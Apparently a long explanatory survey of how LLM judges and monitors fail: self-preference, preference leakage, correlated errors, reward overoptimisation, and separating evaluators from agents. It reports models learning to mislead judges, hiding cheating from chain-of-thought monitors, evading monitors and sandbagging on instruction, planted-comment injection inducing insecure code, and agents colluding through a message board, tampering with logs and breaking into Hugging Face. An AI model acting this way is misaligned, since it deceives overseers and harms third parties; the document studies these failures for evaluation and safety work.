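Comparing different judges on the same answers gives an average same-family advantage of 6.7 points. A simpler method compares one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, but this mixes bias with answer quality. It makes the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge hardly biased at all, and most of that difference comes from Qwen writing the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The same-family advantage didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on a subset, although the two people whose labels they used had agreed on only 266 of 400 items.

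An advantage of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses an LLM judge. The median gap was 1.09 points.

Familiarity may explain much of this preference. The judges typically gave each token of a same-family answer a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that judges prefer text because they find it predictable.

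### Models that check their own actions

Developers sometimes ask a coding agent to review its own patch before submitting it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges the same action more favourably when the conversation implies that the model took it. They asked for a rating in three ways:

- in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message
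- in the same reply in which the model wrote the patch
- as a follow-up question after the model had written it

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen broken one) was 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patches in response to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in the same reply, mainly because it gave broken patches higher scores.

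In another test, the researchers posed as maintainers and planted comments in a project's files to get a model to write insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comments, then asked a model to review them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. More reasoning didn't consistently help.

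It is less clear whether an explicit label has the same effect. In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labelling a selection "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, regardless of who had made the selection. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Their task had no correct answer, so the judges had less evidence to rely on, which may be why labels mattered more.

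In Khullar and colleagues' tests, moving the action into a new conversation avoided most of the problem. Developers may not notice that they need to do this, because they often test a monitor on stored examples written by other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that implied Claude had written them. The experiments used short exchanges, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

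### Preferences passed on through training data

A judge can also favour a model from a different developer if that model learned from the judge's writing. Many developers train smaller "student" models on text generated by larger ones. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced that term for the inflated score a student receives when the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data.

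They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. If a student wins a share w_r of comparisons under its related judge and w_u under the other judge, its leakage is

(w_r − w_u) / (w_r + w_u)

The reported score averages this over the two students being compared. A student that wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other judge has a leakage of 20%.

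Average scores ranged from 16.4% to 27.9% when one of the two generators was Gemini, but were −0.1% and 1.7% when the pair was GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues call the problem widespread, but this pattern suggests that it depends on how much the two judges' preferences differ. The measure can detect only differences between judges, so if GPT-4o and Llama both favoured the same features in both students, the score would be close to zero.

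The effect was smaller for more distant relationships, at least in the one pairing they tested, GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that generated the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The generator learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
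| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The judges identified their students' answers with about chance accuracy, whereas a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up a detectable style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features but keep their meaning, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Withholding the author's name therefore wouldn't prevent this bias, because the judge responds to the text itself.

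Developers often don't disclose where their training data came from, so an evaluator may be unable to tell that a judge and a system are related.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Two models can be similar without any known connection. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how often two models choose the same answer to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Their measure, CAPA, is

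κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities each model gives to each option. The expected agreement, c_exp, assumes that the models are independent and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For questions with n options and models with average probabilities a and b on the right answer,

c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (n − 1)

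Suppose two models each assign a 60% probability to the right answer on average, and each question has five options. Independent models would be expected to agree 0.36 + 0.16/4 = 40% of the time. If these two actually agree 70% of the time, κ is (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.5. A κ of zero would mean that they agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from a difficult benchmark. Each model answered them twice, first as multiple-choice questions to measure accuracy and similarity, and then in its own words. Nine judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

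Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflected accuracy, since more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

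Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but shared ignorance could equally explain it. A judge without the answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so if it holds the same false belief as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer correct even if it has no stylistic preference. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and removing names or stylistic features would help only with affinity bias.

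"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" (February 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If the trend has continued, a stronger judge will make fewer errors, but those errors are more likely to match those of a strong system.

#### The cost of shared errors

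Let p be the system's error rate, q the evaluator's error rate, and φ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong on the same item is

P(both wrong) = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first term is the result when the errors are independent, and the second is what correlation adds. If both error rates are 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09φ.

| Correlation φ | Both wrong | Share of the system's errors that the evaluator misses |
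|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |

The evaluator is 90% accurate in every row, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of a particular system's mistakes it will catch. To estimate that, a developer has to measure its accuracy on the mistakes that system makes.

### A judge used as part of the system

The usual way to validate an LLM judge is to check that it agrees with people on a set of existing systems. Dietz, a researcher in information retrieval, argues that this validation expires when developers start building the judge into their systems. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes a "co-adaptation spiral":

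1. Researchers find that a judge agrees with people about existing search systems, and certify it as an evaluator.
2. Developers use the same kind of judge inside new systems, for instance to rank search results or filter training data. People confirm that the results improve.
3. As more developers do this, the judge increasingly evaluates outputs that a similar judge has already selected. Its scores partly measure each system's access to the judge's preferences.
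4. Worse systems can then outrank better ones, and companies and researchers adopt them.

Suppose a system drafts ten answers and submits the one its judge rates highest. That answer will often be good, but if the judge greatly overrates one draft, the system will submit it, and a leaderboard that uses the same judge will repeat the mistake. The judge may still be useful for choosing among the drafts, but its score is not independent evidence that the choice was good.

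Evaluation can become circular when evaluators and systems share a method. In Dietz's deliberately silly example, researchers define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-ranking method, so BM25 gets a perfect score without being a perfect search engine. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain, which developers now use both to generate answers and to grade them.

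Even a judge that shares no components with the systems it evaluates can distinguish them only by what it can check. Once the best systems pass all its checks, it can't rank them.

Dietz doubts that safeguards on the evaluator's side can solve the problem, because a developer can build anything the evaluator uses into the system too, including a panel of judges or varied prompts. She argues that human judgment can't become a reusable component in the same way. That claim needs some qualification, since reward models are an attempt to make human preferences reusable, but no system can be built around judgments that people haven't made yet. She therefore recommends collecting new human judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle, and using reference material that a language model couldn't reproduce from the question alone.

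This short position paper doesn't measure how far leaderboards have drifted. Its argument is strongest when the same judge or a closely related one is reused, since the circularity is then built in. How quickly a certificate expires in other cases is an open question.

### What the remedies can and can't correct

#### Swapping the order

Showing a judge two answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels out a pure preference for the first answer. But when the judge picks a different winner each time, the result is a tie. Awuni and colleagues' judges gave no usable preference in more than half of the comparisons for this reason. Swapping the order also doesn't remove other biases. The 6.7-point family advantage remained after swapping, and the true figure could be larger because the ties hide any family preference in those comparisons.

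#### Panels of judges

A panel of judges from several developers reduces the influence of any one model family. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the four families. Even a balanced panel may be unfair to a model whose family has no judge on it, since that model gets no same-family advantage.

Panels provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. If n judges have equal error rates and an average correlation ρ between their errors, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges as

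n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten judges and a correlation of ρ = 0.2, n_eff is about 3.6. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

Two studies found that panels of AI judges provide much less independent evidence than their size suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, so even a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than ten independent votes. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one statement follows from another, using items with 100 human labels each. The panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best single judge. A developer who can identify that judge in advance may gain little from paying for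 the other eight.

#### Correction from human labels

Instead of trying to remove a judge's errors, a developer can measure them and correct the total. People label a sample of answers as good or bad, and the developer calculates the judge's sensitivity, q₁ (the share of good answers it passes), and specificity, q₀ (the share of bad answers it fails). If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate is

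pass rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term counts good answers that pass, and the second counts bad answers that pass by mistake. Solving for θ gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and an observed pass rate of 62%,

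θ = (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%

The correction is small here because the judge's harsh and lenient mistakes nearly cancel out. At a true rate of 20%, the same judge would report 34%.

The human sample limits how precise the result can be. If the sample includes 50 bad answers, a measured specificity of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That error alone could put θ anywhere from about 52% to 65%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If the judge is barely better than chance, with a denominator of 0.1, a one-point change in the pass rate moves the estimate by ten points.

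Correcting the total also doesn't identify which 8 of every 62 passing answers in the example are bad. That may be acceptable for a benchmark, but an action classifier has to decide whether to allow one particular command.

The correction fails when the system changes, because q₁ and q₀ describe how the judge performs on a particular mix of answers. Suppose a new version of the system is no better, with a true rate still at 60%, but its bad answers now look more like what the judge prefers. If specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the observed pass rate becomes

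0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%

A developer who applies the old correction gets

(0.70 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.70 ≈ 71%

The system appears to have improved by 11 points without getting any better. Training a system on the judge's scores could easily cause this, and so could switching to a model that shares more of the judge's mistakes. Another method, PPI++, uses human labels on the evaluated system's own answers instead of reusing old error rates, so each new system needs its own labels.

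## What happens when systems are optimised against their evaluator

Human labels can correct a judge's scores only while the system keeps producing the same kind of answer. Training on those scores changes the answers by making high-scoring ones more common, including those the judge scored highly by mistake.

Small errors can grow quickly this way. Suppose 1% of a model's answers praise themselves, and a judge marks those answers slightly too high. If each round of training raises the odds of self-praise by 10%, the odds after 50 rounds are

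(1/99) × 1.1^50 ≈ 1.19

so about 54% of the answers now praise themselves. After 100 rounds, more than 99% do. A developer who had tested the judge on the original model's answers would have seen the error in one answer out of a hundred.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score from an evaluator without doing the task the score is meant to measure. People use the term for three different faults, which the formula v = J(r, x, z) helps to separate. For example, a bug-fixing agent's reward might depend on an LLM judge's verdict on the agent's explanation of its fix.

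| Fault | Where it lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a judge's error | J misapplies the rubric | The rubric asks for the cause of the bug, and the judge accepts an explanation that only mentions the topic |
| A badly specified task | r leaves something out | The rubric rewards completeness but doesn't penalise false statements, so the agent writes a long explanation full of mistakes |
| Altering the measurement | the agent changes z or v | The agent falsifies the test log that the judge reads |

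A more accurate judge would give the agent fewer errors to exploit. But it would still apply an incomplete rubric as written, and a false log would still mislead it.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before the results get worse. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

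They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the model itself towards answers that the proxy scores highly. The distance travelled, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the optimised model's output probabilities differ from the starting model's. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

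best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures how fast the true score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, and returns to zero when d = α/β = 5. The proxy score keeps rising for much longer, so a developer watching only the proxy would see no reason to stop optimising.

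The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which shows how many answers each distance requires.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

In this example, best-of-n is hard to overdo. Ten answers give 72% of the maximum gain, and going from 1,400 to 60,000 loses only 7% of that maximum. Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, because each update builds on the last. Its coefficients also have to be fitted separately. Putting the same two numbers into its formula would move the peak to d = e⁴, or about 55, but that would not show which method is safer.

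Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score s is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then

E[X | s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.8 points of quality. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but quality still rises. Quality can fall only if the noise has a different distribution or optimisation finds answers that the proxy systematically overrates.

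Larger proxies and more training data both improved the gold score. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, did no better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Methods that train directly on pairs of answers, such as the DPO used in Meta-SecAlign, don't use a separate reward model, but they follow the same overoptimisation curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

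The exact numbers from these experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were small and from the GPT-3 generation. The gold model was also built like the proxies, so if both overrated the same kind of answer, the curve would show an improvement.

### Training against LLM judges

It is normally hard to tell when a model starts exploiting an LLM judge, because nobody knows the true quality of its answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a known bias. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. Another looked for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and contributed b = 1 if it found the feature and 0 otherwise:

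reward = rubric score + 0.5b

The small model Qwen3-4B was trained eight times, once with each of four features on each of two datasets. In six runs, the model learned to produce the feature, and its reward kept climbing while its rubric score fell or levelled off. This began between steps 68 and 478, and it began earlier when the feature had tended to accompany good answers at the start of training, presumably because the model was already learning to produce both. That pattern rests on only six runs.

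The exploitation lowered performance on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by an LLM judge, some of the damaged models showed little or no decline. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewarded the same habits.

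The bonus for self-praise was large: a rubric score above 0.5 counted as a success, so self-praise could be worth as much as doing a passable job. A model might take longer to exploit subtler biases, or might never discover them. The hacking was at least visible to an outside auditor. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in training rewards, an AI agent that examined the logs without access to the judge flagged all six runs.

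*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by how much the gap grows between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. If the training judge overrates every answer by five points, the gap stays at five. But if it overrates only long answers, the gap grows as training makes answers longer, which is how the static preferences of LLM judges become a problem for training.

#### From one error in ten to two in three

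Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied errors that judges make without any added bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. A panel of three leading models from different developers checked the results but had no influence on the reward.

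Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check but all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited on the original model's answers | New credits that the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
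| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The middle column covers all criteria, while the last covers only those that training had just taught the model to satisfy. Comparing them shows that although the judge wrongly credited about one criterion in ten overall, most of the new credit it gave as a reward signal was undeserved.

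The rise from 39% to 65% doesn't by itself prove that the model exploited the judge more often, because the share would also rise if real improvements became rarer while the number of mistakes stayed the same. But the HealthBench results confirm that the weak judge eventually did harm. The medical model trained against it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end.

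Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by type of mistake. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, with nearly the same proportions of the three types.

They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the model the rubric, recorded its answers, and calculated how likely it was to give those answers without seeing the rubric. This probability rose while the model was really learning what the rubric asked for. Within each run, its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the training reward gave no sign of when to stop. Each setting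 had only one training run, so the exact timing may be partly luck.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that writes out its reasoning should be harder to exploit than one that gives a score immediately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, used those judges to train other models, and then had the gold judge score the finished models.

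Every model trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up with nearly perfect scores from that judge and poor scores from the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the decline in gold-judge scores but did not prevent it. The judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not indicate this. In the table, 100 would mean perfect agreement with the gold judge.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores over the course of training |
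|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 86.0 | failed to reach a high level |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning too | 89.3 | kept rising |

When models were trained with reasoning judges, as in the last row, the gold judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then shot up. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way and found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge. The answers consistently avoided the task and included text that made the judge overrate them. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to include a warning about this pattern didn't prevent it.

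The same trick worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult questions, but a Llama model trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers reached 86.2% on those questions, again by misleading the judge.

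The training judge learned to reason from the gold judge, and probably picked up some of its weaknesses. A model that learned to exploit the training judge could then exploit the gold judge too. The results for judges trained on scores alone fit this explanation, since exploiting them didn't fool the gold judge. But inherited weaknesses can't explain everything, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. Only the Llama models did so well on Arena-Hard, so success against one judge doesn't always carry over to another. Still, a developer can't assume that a stronger judge will catch what a weaker one misses.

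Accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to which judge will train a better model. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, but produced better models when used for training. A fixed test draws only on answers that existed when it was written, while training against a judge keeps turning up new answers that the judge gets wrong.

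### When the judge follows an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the original medical model with the version trained against the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers without rubrics.

On a seven-point scale without rubrics, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The panel read the rubrics correctly, but the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. Training made answers longer, with more claims and more false ones.

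Such a rubric can easily come about, because an author can list the facts that a good medical answer should mention, but not every falsehood that a bad one might. Mahmoud and colleagues accept that their evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, since they didn't train a model on rewritten rubrics. Judges without rubrics are also biased, but LLM judges favour long answers more often than short ones, so a simple length bias would have pushed the verdict the other way.

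In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to a rubric's wording can affect models trained on the judge's labels, even when the judge looks accurate.

Companies face the same incentive when they compete on public benchmarks. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this in *Strategic Evaluation* as a game in which an evaluator publishes its tasks and a developer then decides what to improve. If the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, no fixed, published set can guarantee that the developer will work on the tasks it leaves out. The developer can target the evaluation just by knowing which kinds of skill count, without seeing the test questions or breaking any rule.

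### What a model learns besides the task

A reward shows that an answer scored well, but not what the model learned from it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent learned to run to the right. Nobody could have used the training score to tell whether its goal was to collect the coin or to run right.

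A model that earns rewards by cheating might learn a narrow trick or something more general. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learned reward hacking had spread to other behaviour. Fixing the faulty training tasks afterwards may not be enough, because what the model learned from them can affect its work on other tasks.

### Rewards on the chain of thought

One way to find out why a model did something is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Many developers have a second model monitor this text for signs of cheating. They may be tempted to make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that training discourages whatever the monitor catches.

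Training may teach a model to stop mentioning its cheating instead of to stop cheating. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a correct result and loses 1 point for a flag from the monitor. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, while cheating always produces a result that passes.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 |
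| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more reward than open cheating, but hidden cheating earns the most. Whether a model learns to hide its cheating depends on whether it ever does so during training, since training can only reinforce what the model does.

Developers who try to avoid such rewards have still applied them by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that graders had read the chain of thought during part of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability, its term for how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

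Redwood was harsher about another developer in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reward function may not have penalised what the exposed reasoning contained, so the 8% figure doesn't show how strongly training pushed the model to hide anything.

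#### How readable the newest models are

OpenAI's earlier results were reassuring. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then used didn't seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. A later post was titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

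OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. But its system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline on the standard evaluations. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card calls the decline "substantial".

OpenAI also says that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misalignment in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, a model whose reasoning revealed less would also receive fewer flags. Evidence from the agents' actions would be more convincing.

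None of this shows that rewards on the chain of thought caused the decline. Astra also differs from earlier models in its architecture, which uses "looped" Transformers. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, fearing that other companies would extend the technique until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. A developer could then lose this source of evidence without having rewarded a model for hiding anything.

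### When the agent can reach the scorer

The models discussed so far could raise their scores only by changing their answers. An agent with tools may also be able to find the answer key, change the records a scorer reads, or interfere with the scorer itself.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

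OpenAI and outside investigators published more detailed accounts in late August. Two of the investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to work in isolation but coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

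Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, so they didn't need to steal solutions. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' judgement that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

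The correction about motive matters for evaluation design because locking away the answer key would have helped only if the first explanation had been right. These agents could already produce passing answers and were worried about how the scorer would treat them. Uncertainty about the scorer usually makes an evaluator harder to game, but here it seems to have given the agents a reason to attack.

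The incident also combined two faults that are easy to confuse: exploiting a weakness in the test by producing an answer without solving the problem, and altering the evidence of what happened by tampering with logs. SC Magazine UK adds that much of the activity on the message board concerned challenges described as "impossible". If nobody can complete a task honestly, anyone who passes must have cheated. Such a task is useful for detecting cheating in an evaluation, but in training it would be especially badly specified, because the model could earn rewards only by cheating.

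The investigators had good access but only six days at OpenAI's offices. They used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits but weren't paid for the report. Any motive attributed to the agents is also an interpretation of what they wrote and did, and different agents may have had different aims. The report notes that the agents' judgement and reliability were much worse than those of human researchers, but this is only partly reassuring because poor judgement didn't prevent the break-in. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a warning from researchers that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

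#### One model, three measurements

Cheating can make a benchmark result hard to interpret even if the evaluator catches it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

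The highest of the three figures for this model is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheated tasks as failures can only lower the estimate, and it may understate the model's ability because the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes can only raise the estimate, and it gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheated tasks avoids both assumptions, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the ones removed.

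Any rule for handling cheating also depends on detecting it. If a model cheats on 20 out of 100 tasks and the evaluator detects half of these cases, 10 false successes remain in the results under any rule.

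## Separating the evaluator from what it judges

An agent can influence its evaluator through the text the evaluator reads, through training on the evaluator's verdicts, or by tampering with the computer the evaluator runs on. The company that built the agent also has influence, because it usually decides who evaluates the agent and on what terms. Developers have started to limit all of these kinds of influence. The best documented measure restricts what an action classifier may read.

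### What the evaluator sees

In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, an action classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to approve each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's prose and all tool outputs. In the formula v = J(r, x, z), x is the proposed call, and z contains only the user's messages and the earlier calls.

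Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent might use it to argue for its command, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. In the bug-fixing example, the classifier would get the developer's request and the install command, but not the issue thread or the agent's explanation of why the package is necessary. The default rules let an agent install packages that the project already lists as dependencies, but this exemption doesn't cover a package that only a stranger's comment recommends.

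The drawback is that the classifier can't see where the agent's information came from. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up. CaMeL records where information came from, but auto mode works with an agent that reads outside text and acts on it in the same context.

Anthropic also tested two other versions of the classifier. The first could read the agent's messages and the tool results, and it did worse on a set of overreaching actions, possibly because the agent's framing influenced its verdicts. The second read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The post gives no figures for either version. Because the first version added messages and tool results together, the test can't show which of them made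 it do worse.

#### From proposed action to verdict

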